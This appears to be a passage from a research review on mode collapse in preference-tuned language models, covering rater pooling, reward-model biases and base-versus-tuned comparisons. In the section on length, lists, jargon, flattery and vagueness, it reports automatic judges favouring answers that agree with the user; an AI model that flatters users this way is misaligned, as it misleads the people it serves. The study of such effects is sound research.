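The derivation also uses the base model both to measure typicality and as the reference, whereas in ordinary RLHF the reference is the model that SFT produced. If SFT has already changed which answers are common, typicality bias pulls towards the answers most likely under the base model, which may not be the most likely under the reference model. Collapse is also not the only possible outcome. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts the typicality finding but reports that, with some models and data sets, a model's answers are more varied than the data it should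 match.

### When raters have different favourites

Typicality bias is a habit that raters share. Tuning can also favour bland answers when raters have nothing in common except a second choice.

Suppose 45% of raters love answer A, 45% love answer C, and 10% love a bland answer B. Everyone who loves A or C ranks B second, and those who love B split evenly between A and C for second place. When raters compare B with A, everyone who loves B or C chooses B, so B wins by 55% to 45%. B beats C by the same margin, and A and C tie.

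The Bradley-Terry formula fits these results exactly. A and C have equal rewards, and B's reward is higher by log(55 ÷ 45), or about 0.20. If the reference model gives each answer a third of the probability, the target at β = 0.05 gives B about 96.5% and A and C about 1.7% each, so the nine in ten raters who prefer A or C almost never receive their favourite answer.

The caution in this example comes from pooling the raters, which gives the inoffensive answer a higher reward before reinforcement learning begins. The RLHF objective itself is risk-neutral. It maximises average reward and has no penalty for answers that divide opinion, so if A had the same reward as B, the objective would treat them alike, however many people disliked A.

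Pooling can also favour a divisive answer. If 60% of raters ranked A first and 40% ranked C first, with B second for everyone, A would win both its comparisons by 60 to 40. At β = 0.05, A would get more than 99% of the probability, although 40% of raters ranked it last. Bland answers win when no distinctive answer has majority support, which seems likely for jokes, stories and other matters of taste.

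### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. A reward model gives each answer one score, so it must combine the ratings from all these contexts. Siththaranjan et al. prove that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, a fully flexible reward model ranks answers by their Borda count.

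The Borda count is an old voting rule. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. In the example, 100 raters give B 110 points and give A and C 95 each. B wins, although it would come last if only first choices counted. Siththaranjan and colleagues define the count for reward models as the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives, which produces the same ranking.

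An answer's Borda count is also, in effect, its average percentile in the raters' individual rankings. A rater who adores A and one who only mildly prefers it both place it at the top, so they add equally to its count. Suppose that raters in the example enjoy their favourite answer at 10 points, their second choice at 3 and their last at 0. Average enjoyment is then 4.65 for A and C but only 3.7 for B. If the second choice is worth 6 points instead, B has the highest average, 6.4 against 4.8. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons could tell them apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the order of average enjoyment from such data.

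One example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Mentioning it would take a little of the majority's attention, but might decide whether other students can afford college. Comparisons record only that most people preferred the answer without it.

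Pooling raters' opinions is harmless if they vary around the average in the same way for every answer, because the reward model then still ranks answers by average enjoyment. It causes problems when some answers divide raters more than others, as distinctive answers usually do compared with bland ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that the opposite error, catering to whoever feels most strongly, could be dangerous.

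Developers' instructions to raters are another form of hidden context, and a more direct source of caution. In HH-RLHF, a data set from Anthropic, half the comparisons concern which answer is more helpful and half which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the one trained on both. But on ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the answer people found more helpful. The reward for a refusal therefore depends heavily on what developers ask raters to judge.

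In the same study, the researchers trained a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer, then judged answers by the bottom of that range. This is real risk aversion, and standard RLHF has no such step. With this method, the harmful answer won on fewer of the jailbreak prompts (13.4%).

### One reward function for several groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measure the cost of pooling to particular groups. In their model, the population's preference between two answers is the average of each group's preference, weighted by the group's share of the ratings. A single reward model learns this average. They prove a minimum distance between its parameters and those that would fit a given group:

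distance ≥ ε × (1 − share) ÷ 4D

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and D limits the size of the numerical features that represent an answer. If two groups are equally distinctive, the minimum is nine times as large for a group that supplies 10% of the ratings as for one that supplies 90%. A second theorem extends this result to the tuned model, which gives the group less reward than a model tuned for it alone. The minimum loss grows as β shrinks.

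Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, which is accurate in the limited sense that a single reward function cannot fit groups that want different things. It does not prove that a tuned model must drop modes. A model that gave A half the time and C half the time would also fall short of what each camp wants, but its answers would still vary.

In their experiment with film reviews, they set up a majority that wanted positive text and did not care about length, and a minority that wanted concise text and did not care about sentiment. The model tuned on the pooled preferences wrote very positive text but did not keep it concise, even though a short, positive review would have satisfied both groups.

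### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that most minority votes are not mistakes, which weakens the case for sharpening a majority preference. The paper examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two data sets that keep each rater's judgement. Excluding cases where everyone saw only a slight difference or none, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

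Three of the researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each. The most common was how long or detailed an answer should be, which contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Others were formatting, personal taste in creative writing, and ambiguous prompts. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. The labels are partly guesswork, and the researchers agreed only moderately on them, but errors would have to be far more common than they found to account for most of the disagreement.

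A well-fitted reward model should give two answers similar scores when raters are evenly split. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the gap between reward models' scores was about as large on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority vote did not fix this. The size of the gap was slightly worse than chance at identifying which pairs raters had disagreed on. The calculations for the 60/40 and 55/45 splits assume that the reward model reproduces the split, so they may understate how strongly tuning suppresses a minority preference.

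Automatic judges, which are language models prompted to choose the better of two answers, have a similar fault. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 73.8% of disputed pairs and 73.1% of pairs with strong agreement. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often in disputed pairs (57.3%) than in pairs with strong agreement (64.6%).

These judges do not always favour the most cautious answer. When human raters disagreed over whether complying with a request was better than refusing it, the judges chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Among refusals, they usually preferred those that suggested professional help to those that only said the model could not comply. For ambiguous prompts, they gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user to clarify. If developers train a model on such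 verdicts, the answers it is most likely to keep giving are accommodating ones that offer something to every reader.

### Equally good answers with unequal scores

Most preference data sets have only a few ratings for each answer, too few to show whether opinion is evenly divided. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each item. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, people rated 15 answers on a five-point scale and compared 10 pairs of answers, giving 31,250 ratings in total. People often disagreed, and many different answers to the same prompt had similar average ratings.

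Jiang and colleagues compared these averages with scores from six leading reward models, four automatic judges and 56 language models, which scored each answer by how predictable it was. All three types of score tracked human ratings less well when answers were similar in quality and when raters disagreed most. The result held across several ways of selecting the answers.

Part of this decline would be expected with any scoring system. When answers have nearly equal average ratings, there is little variation for a score to track, so the correlation falls even if the reward model scores them just as accurately. An average of 25 ratings is also less precise when the ratings vary widely. The finding still matters for mode dropping, because even a small scoring error can determine which of two equally liked answers scores higher.

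Reward models must make the same error repeatedly for the answers that remain after tuning to resemble each other in style. Accidental errors would remove different kinds of answer on different prompts.

### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for repeated errors of this kind. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, technical jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. A second rewrite removed the exaggeration, so both versions were rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. Four reward models and three automatic judges scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

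The models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and they contradicted the human majority in about 39%. The results for individual features varied a great deal:

- **Lists:** The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time. People liked lists too, and the reward models contradicted them in only about 15% of cases.
- **Jargon and vagueness:** Reward models contradicted the human majority more than half the time, favouring technical language and broad, unspecific claims much more often than people did.
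- **Length:** The models preferred the padded version about 60% of the time, and often against the human majority.
- **Agreement with the user:** Reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did. Automatic judges chose them in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

Some of these preferences can be traced to the training data. In a sample of the comparisons used to train all four reward models, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one, and the equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. Lists and jargon may often accompany good content, and a reward model can learn to reward them instead of the content. Averaged over the five features, the presence of a feature in the controlled pairs had a slight negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive correlation with the reward models'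 choices (+0.36).

A modest preference like this is enough to make a style nearly universal. Suppose a reward model turns the 65.5% into a bonus for lists, and the reference model uses lists half the time. At β = 0.1, the target uses them 99.8% of the time. Unlike a preference for one joke, the bonus applies to every prompt where a list is possible, so it also reduces across-input diversity.

Vagueness is the feature closest to playing safe. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague claims less because such claims are harder to prove wrong. Their experiment does not test that explanation, and most of the vagueness questions concerned research on language processing, where vague answers are an obvious flaw. An answer can also be vague without expressing doubt, as in "exercise supports health". The study did not vary how confident the answers sounded, so it does not show whether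 raters prefer hedging to confidence.

Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected the reward models by training them on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature. The average gap between how often the models and people chose exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, with the largest corrections for jargon and vagueness. Disagreement with people about flattery rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had initially chosen flattering answers slightly less often than the human raters did, and the extra training widened that difference.

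## Comparisons of released base and tuned models

The easiest way to look for mode dropping is to compare samples from a released base model and its tuned version, which requires no training. Such comparisons can show that variety fell, but they are less useful for showing why, because developers usually change several things between the two releases and do not always describe them. An early dispute over OpenAI's models shows how easily people can pick the wrong cause.

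### The text-davinci models

In 2022, OpenAI's public interface displayed the probability of each token, so users could see how likely a model's possible answers were without drawing hundreds of samples. One researcher asked text-davinci-002, a tuned version of GPT-3, for a random integer between 0 and 100, and it strongly favoured 97. An older base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Across several wordings of the request, the tuned model's top number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%. When the prompt asked for the roll of a fair six-sided die, text-davinci-002 gave 6 a probability of more than 73%.

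The model's output could also be nearly deterministic for whole sentences. Its typical reply to "Are bugs real?" was that there is no one answer and that individuals must decide for themselves, and many of the tokens in that reply had probabilities above 99%. When the researcher changed words partway through the reply and let the model continue, it often returned to the same closing sentence, sometimes word for word.

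A lower temperature alone would not explain the missing answers. If tuning had only sharpened the base model's probabilities, a higher temperature should have brought them back. At a temperature of 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense before any sensible alternatives appeared.

Some of these examples were less extreme than they looked. For the question about bugs, another user measured probabilities of about 36% for the evasive opening, 38% for "Yes" and 12% for "Bugs are real". The effect also depended on the prompt. When the prompt imitated a Python session about to print a random number, text-davinci-002 gave a flatter spread of numbers than davinci did.

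OpenAI's documentation showed that the company had used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, on text-davinci-002. The training text consisted of examples written by people and model-written answers to which raters had given the top score of 7 out of 7. For months before this came out, almost everyone who discussed these results assumed that RLHF had caused them.

Even with this correction, RLHF may have indirectly narrowed text-davinci-002's answers. According to an OpenAI researcher, the highly rated answers used to fine-tune it came from a mix of earlier tuned models, with probably very few from base models. If RLHF had already narrowed the answers of some of those tuned models, text-davinci-002 would have learned to give similarly narrow answers. OpenAI did not say how it had trained the earlier models.

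### A test on a model that did use RLHF

OpenAI trained its next release, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. In 2023 researchers compared it with text-davinci-002 and with code-davinci-002, the base model from which both were derived. The davinci model in the earlier comparison was not the direct ancestor of either. The researchers measured the entropy of the next token, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and zero when one token is certain.

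The RLHF model did not concentrate on 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the tuned models. The group also retested a story prompt on which text-davinci-002 had kept ending the scene by having the narrator leave. The older davinci did the same in six of ten attempts. But they ran that test at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model repeat its most likely continuation, so the result is weak evidence about variety under ordinary sampling.

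The group suggested that the KL penalty explains the difference, since supervised fine-tuning normally has no such penalty. They pointed out that the KL divergence limits how far entropy can fall. The limit is too loose to offer much protection. In the earlier example, where tuning drops three of four equally likely answers, entropy falls to zero for a penalty of only about 0.07 units of reward.

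Critics objected mainly to the measurement, because the entropy of a single token can be high even if every answer ends the same way. OpenAI had once tuned a model to write positive text, and its stories kept ending in wedding parties, although the wording before that could vary. Users also reported that text-davinci-003 wrote sentimental rhyming verse almost whatever they asked for, while text-davinci-002 readily changed form and subject. These were impressions without counts, but they concerned whole answers, which the entropy test did not cover. Two of the test's four prompts also imitated a Python session or a command line, and text-davinci-002 had already behaved normally on such prompts.

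The dispute showed that supervised fine-tuning can sharply narrow a model's range of outputs without reinforcement learning, but not that RLHF is harmless. The two tuned models differed in training data as well as training method, and OpenAI published neither data set. To attribute a difference to the training method, researchers need models that differ only in that method, or at least tuned models that share a base model.

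### When a single answer is what the user wants

There is a good case for narrow answers, because a tuned model is meant to do what the user asked as well as it can, whereas a base model is meant to imitate the full range of text that might come next. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model's evidence makes it 80% likely. The most useful reply is always "Probably". A model that replied "Yes" in 80% of conversations and "No" in the other 20% would give more varied but much less useful answers. People who use base models often lower the temperature for the same reason.

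The defence holds only if the wording of the model's answers expresses its uncertainty. A less capable model may output "Yes" every time, so that the 20% of doubt shows up in neither the wording nor the variation between samples. Variation is also useful when a user wants to choose among several drafts, or when software takes a majority vote over many attempts at a problem. Standard RLHF cannot reward variation in those cases because it scores each answer separately.

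Tuning can also remove doubt from a model's probabilities. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the tuned model was less so. In theory, a small β would have this effect, because it would make the model more certain whether or not its knowledge justified it. But a model could be badly calibrated on such questions and still write varied stories, so this result is only indirect evidence about mode dropping.

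A fairer test of lost variety needs a task where no single answer is best and the ideal probabilities are known.

### Random numbers and games

Random numbers and simple games meet both conditions. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four models tuned from it, all at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta tuned one of them, Llama-Instruct, using SFT, DPO and fine-tuning on selected samples. The other three come from successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe: SFT only, SFT followed by DPO, and the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

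West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. The base model's answers were much closer to uniform than those of the tuned models, which favoured 7. Llama-Instruct gave 7 most of the time. They measured the deviation from equal counts with the χ² statistic, which is zero when all numbers are equally common. It was roughly ten or more times as high for the tuned models as for the base model. The base model also gave 7 more often than any other number, so tuning seems to have strengthened an existing bias.

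For the 8-billion-parameter models, West and Potts raised each tuned model's temperature until its entropy was at least as high as the base model's, but the numbers it generated were still less uniform than the base model's. Much of the extra randomness went into outputs that were not valid numbers.

When asked for ten random numbers in one reply, the tuned models looked better. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tülu models used the numbers more evenly overall than the base model, but partly by avoiding repeats. A truly random sequence of ten numbers from 0 to 10 most often contains three repetitions, as the base model's sequences did. Every tuned model's sequences most often contained none, which would happen by chance in only about one in 650 sequences. A model can avoid repeats within one reply because the numbers it has already written are part of its input, but it has no such information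 about its replies to other users.

The games measured how much being predictable hurts a model's results. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and played whatever would beat the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the place the model was most likely to choose. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

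| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Tülu, SFT only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, SFT and DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

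The base model did best in all four columns but was still far from random. In rock-paper-scissors, its most likely move typically had a probability of about 50%, compared with 33% for a perfect player. The larger Llama-Instruct was almost completely predictable in some rounds. All the tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which resembles a common human habit.

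These scores measure how predictable the models are, not how well they would play against people, because an ordinary opponent can't read a model's probabilities. They do show that the narrowing extends to tasks where it can only do harm. It can't be defended here as choosing the single best answer, because a fixed move is the worst possible strategy against an opponent who knows it.

SFT alone hurt performance less than the longer recipes did in most of these tests. In hide-and-seek, however, even the SFT-only models did worse than the base model, by 52 points at the smaller size and 45 at the larger.

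### Poems and stories

Creative writing is closer to what people use chatbots for, but it has no correct distribution to compare against, so West and Potts ran small poetry contests. They took the 70-billion-parameter versions of the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu recipe, and used five four-line poems from each on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference, with 60 comparisons for each of the 12 contests.

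The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects but never the most pleasant, and people preferred its poem overall on only one subject. Their preferences correlated moderately with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If the people who rate training data have similar tastes, preference training will reward pleasant poems and give original ones no advantage.

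Four subjects and 20 poems per model are too few for precise estimates. "Original" can also mean merely odd, and the base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference. Still, the loss of variety is easy to see in the poems. All five of Llama-Instruct's coffee poems begin with one of two lines, "Rich aroma fills the air" or "Steaming cup, aromatic delight", and all five of its sleep poems begin with "Softly". The base model's five coffee poems open in five different ways, and the poem that won for originality is about adenosine and neurotransmitters.

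Later comparisons found the same direction of change in other models. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) tested models on continuing Reddit conversations. In every pair, the base model's continuations were more varied than its tuned counterpart's, whether measured by shared wording, similarity of meaning or the Vendi score. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" from released base models and their official tuned versions. The tuned models' stories varied much less in meaning, and larger tuned models generally produced less varied stories than smaller ones. Greater size does not seem to fix the problem. West and Potts also found that when models were asked for a single random number, the 70-billion-parameter models' answers were less uniformly distributed than those of the smaller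 models.

Comparing a released base model with its official tuned version keeps the architecture and pretraining data fixed, which the early comparisons of OpenAI's models did not. These comparisons leave little doubt that tuning as a whole reduces variety under ordinary prompts. They cannot show how much of the reduction comes from the example answers, the ratings or the training objective, because the official tuned version was trained with all three.

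### The trade-off with standard benchmarks

West and Potts plotted their results against scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of standard tests. The tuned models scored higher on the leaderboard but lower on randomness and games. We would expect this if tuning trains a model to give the most likely answer, which helps on questions with one correct answer and hurts on other tasks.

The plot covers one base model at two sizes and a handful of recipes, none of which was designed to preserve variety, so it does not show that the trade-off is unavoidable. The larger SFT-only model's respectable score in hide-and-seek suggests that recipes differ in how much they reduce variety.

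Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern across 23 open models and 13 languages in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. A model's answers tended to be more repetitive, relative to people's answers to the same prompts, in languages it translated well. Part of this link may be an artefact, because incoherent text counts as varied and the smallest models sometimes produced it in languages other than English.

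### Repetition across companies

Jiang and colleagues, whose collection of human ratings appeared in the previous section, also tested whether switching to another company's chatbot would help a user who finds one repetitive. They selected 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1. They sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, a common setting that removes some variety from every model's answers.

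Jiang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of answers, which is near 1 for answers with almost the same meaning and near 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the highest averages were between models from different companies, such as 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

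These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request would normally be. Jiang and colleagues compared them with randomly paired answers, mostly to different requests, which had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request would exceed that. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a stricter baseline of paired answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers judged whether two ideas differed.

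Much, but not all, of the measured similarity thus comes from answering the same request in the same general style. When Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method intended to increase variety, 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The strict baseline may be too strict, because it comes from the models' own answers and so includes any style they share.

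### Metaphors about time

The best-known example in the Hivemind study is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues mapped 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and described two visible groups, a large one in which time is a river and a small one in which time is a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by having a language model label what each answer compared time to. They used 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had supplied, from 43 of the models in the original study. The river appeared in 90.2% of them. The next most common image, a thief, appeared in 4.5%, and weaving appeared in 3.3%. The remaining answers contained many rare images, and a large share of those came from a single model that replied with lists of ideas.

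The original description was therefore wrong about the second group, but the corrected example is more striking, since nearly all the answers fell into one mode. That is close to mode collapse in the strict sense. The two-dimensional map was misleading because it discards most of the information in the embeddings. In a new set of answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation.

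Time is also an unusually favourable example. Answers from the same model varied least for time among the twelve subjects tested, which included love, food and the Internet. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, so a group of people might choose it often too, but neither study collected people's metaphors for comparison.

The new set also gives some idea of whether recent models have improved. It came from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest of which were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 answers about time, down from 90.2%, but many answers offered several metaphors to choose from. Five of the models gave most of these answers. Among answers that committed to one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1%, and the effective number of images was 1.86, below the 2 that two equally common images would give.

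Across all twelve subjects, the average similarity among a model's own answers was 0.805, about what Jiang and colleagues had found with their requests. The average combines recent models with older ones such as GPT-4o, so it cannot be used to rank the newest, and developers have since released successors to those. But the average should have been lower if the models of 2025 and 2026 had largely solved the problem.

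### What agreement between companies can reveal

Different companies' models can give similar answers without copying each other, as the coffee jokes show. The invented base model tells its four jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, so two answers drawn from it match 30% of the time. If two companies start from such a model and independently tune it to the 88%, 11%, 1% and 0% of the earlier example, their answers match 79% of the time. If the second company's tuning had instead made the "depresso" joke the favourite, at 88%, and the mugged coffee joke the runner-up, at 11%, each model would be just as repetitive, but their answers would match only 19% of the time.

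High similarity between different companies' models therefore suggests that the models keep the same modes. Accidents in individual training runs would not produce this, so there must be a shared cause. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists several possible causes: overlapping web text such as Common Crawl, similar architectures, the same next-token objective in pretraining, and overlapping fine-tuning methods. Raters with similar tastes could have the same effect.

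Another possible cause is distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. This can pass on a narrowed set of answers even if the second developer uses no human ratings. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination from model-written text as possible explanations, but could not test either because companies keep their training data secret. Similarity scores alone cannot distinguish these causes, and the study did not compare the models before and after tuning.

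The agreement between models is also far from complete. In the multilingual study, Davey and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.857 between two answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models, so switching models recovers some variety. For each request, Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers, which came from about 8 of the 25 models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that these answers would have come from about 22 models if all the models had been interchangeable.

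Reinforcement learning could be the only cause of the repetition even though it appears in all 13 languages. Davey and colleagues argue that the spread across languages rules this out, but companies tune a model once and then offer it in many languages, so a pattern the model acquired in tuning could appear in all of them. Evidence on this point has to come from base models.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) had three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, complete metaphors on five subjects, with 100 samples for each. The metaphors were more varied with a plain introduction than when the researchers added a short chatbot-style opening, "Sure! Happy to help." With the plain introduction, Llama's images for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When only the opening was added, Llama used a river in 87% of its metaphors about time, and the other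 two models used a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

Some of the agreement between different companies' models was present before tuning. All three base models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. For other subjects, their most common comparisons differed, as with time, or were related, as with hope, which they compared to a light, a candle or a lighthouse.

The experiment also complicates every comparison between base and tuned models, because the measured gap depends on how the researcher prompts the base model. A base model continues a neutral prompt as any of the many people who write on the web, but after a chatbot's opening it predicts what a chatbot would write, and a narrow set of answers may be an accurate prediction. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge, may have been pretrained on more text in the style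 of instructions and answers. A base model trained on such text is an imperfect baseline for measuring the effects of tuning.

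## Experiments that change one training stage at a time

To find out which round of tuning removes variety, researchers either train the intermediate models themselves or measure the ones that open developers publish after each stage. If variety disappears during SFT, the RLHF objective can't be responsible, because RLHF comes later. The example answers used in SFT can't fully explain a loss that occurs only after that stage.

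### SFT and RLHF on the same task

Kirk and colleagues ran the first careful test of this kind. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts and the short summaries their writers had added. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and applied RLHF to the fine-tuned (SFT) model. The SFT and RLHF models differ only in the extra RLHF stage, since they share a base model, a task and a set of example answers.

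When each model wrote 16 summaries of the same post, the RLHF model's summaries were much more alike than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning. The RLHF model's summaries were only slightly less varied than the SFT model's when each model wrote one summary for each of 500 posts.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of open models. The table gives the average embedding distance between summaries, which is higher when the summaries vary more in meaning.

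| OPT model size | Per-input, SFT | Per-input, RLHF | Across-input, SFT | Across-input, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 350 million | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

RLHF removed 69% to 87% of the SFT model's per-input diversity, with the largest loss in the largest model. The loss of across-input diversity is less reliable, since it disappears at 6.7 billion parameters. The experiment gives strong evidence that RLHF makes answers to the same prompt more alike, and weaker evidence that it gives answers to different prompts a common style.

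Both models learned from the same example answers, so those answers alone cannot explain the difference. But RLHF adds both a new kind of data, the human comparisons, and a new objective, and the experiment does not show which of the two caused the difference. It also leaves out the base model, so it measures what RLHF removes from an SFT model but not what SFT had already removed.

### Choosing with the reward model instead of training on it

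Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model without reinforcement learning, through best-of-16 sampling. The SFT model generates 16 summaries, the reward model scores them, and the output is the summary with the highest score. The raters' preferences therefore affect the output without changing the SFT model.

Best-of-16 summaries of different posts were about as varied as the SFT model's, or more so, in both wording and meaning, and GPT-4 rated them above the RLHF model's summaries. Selecting summaries by the reward model's scores was therefore not enough to make summaries of different posts alike. Something about training on the rewards made them alike, and on this task that training did not produce better summaries than picking the highest-scoring candidate.

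The comparison does not rule out the reward model as a cause of per-input narrowing, because the main per-input results cover only SFT and RLHF. Best-of-16 can drastically narrow the answers to one prompt. Suppose a reward model always ranks the mugged-coffee joke first, and the SFT model produces it 40% of the time. The joke is selected whenever it appears at least once among the 16 samples, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6^16, or 99.97%.

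Best-of-16 is also a limited form of optimisation. It can return an answer only if the SFT model produces it in one of 16 attempts, so it can make any answer at most 16 times as likely. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can make a very rare phrase appear in almost every answer. The difference between the two methods may therefore reflect the strength of the optimisation as well as its type.

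For the OPT models, Kirk and colleagues chose the best of 64 summaries for each post. The chosen summaries varied slightly less across posts than the SFT model's at every model size. At 6.7 billion parameters, they also varied slightly less than the RLHF model's (0.71 against 0.73). So the contrast between selecting and training is clear for LLaMA but not for the largest OPT model.

### Awkward results

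On the entailment test, the LLaMA SFT and RLHF models scored about the same, so the summaries did not become more alike in every respect. Summaries can become more similar in wording and gist and still contain as many conflicting claims. This result does not hold for every model, since the OPT models lost per-input diversity on the same test at every size.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at models trained to follow general instructions and saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspected this was because their measures suit short texts, while answers to instructions are long and RLHF makes them longer. Another possible explanation is that the SFT examples for these models came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with reinforcement learning. If that model's answers were already narrow, the SFT model would have learned to answer narrowly too, leaving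 less diversity for RLHF to remove.

Kirk and colleagues trained summarisation models with the KL penalty coefficient, β, set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. A larger β led to lower per-input diversity and generally to worse summaries, although in theory it should preserve more variety.

At β = 1, the target does not amplify the raters' preferences, so it should keep much of the SFT model's variety. A model that ends up narrow at this setting probably did not reach the target, which suggests that the training process, rather than the objective, is a source of narrowing in these runs. Kirk and colleagues did not identify the cause.

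### Varied tokens and varied answers

The stage that seems responsible for mode dropping can depend on what the researcher measures. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models under controlled conditions. They separately tracked the spread of next-token probabilities and the variety of finished answers through each tuning step. SFT and the reward-based step affected the two quantities differently.

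A model can have low entropy per token and several modes, or high entropy per token and only one. For example, a model might pick one of four openings at random, each leading to a different, fixed story of 100 tokens. Its entropy for the whole story is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39, which averages 0.014 per token. A second model might always tell the same story but choose between two equally likely synonyms at each of the 100 positions. Its entropy averages 0.69 per token, fifty times as much, even though it has one mode instead of four.

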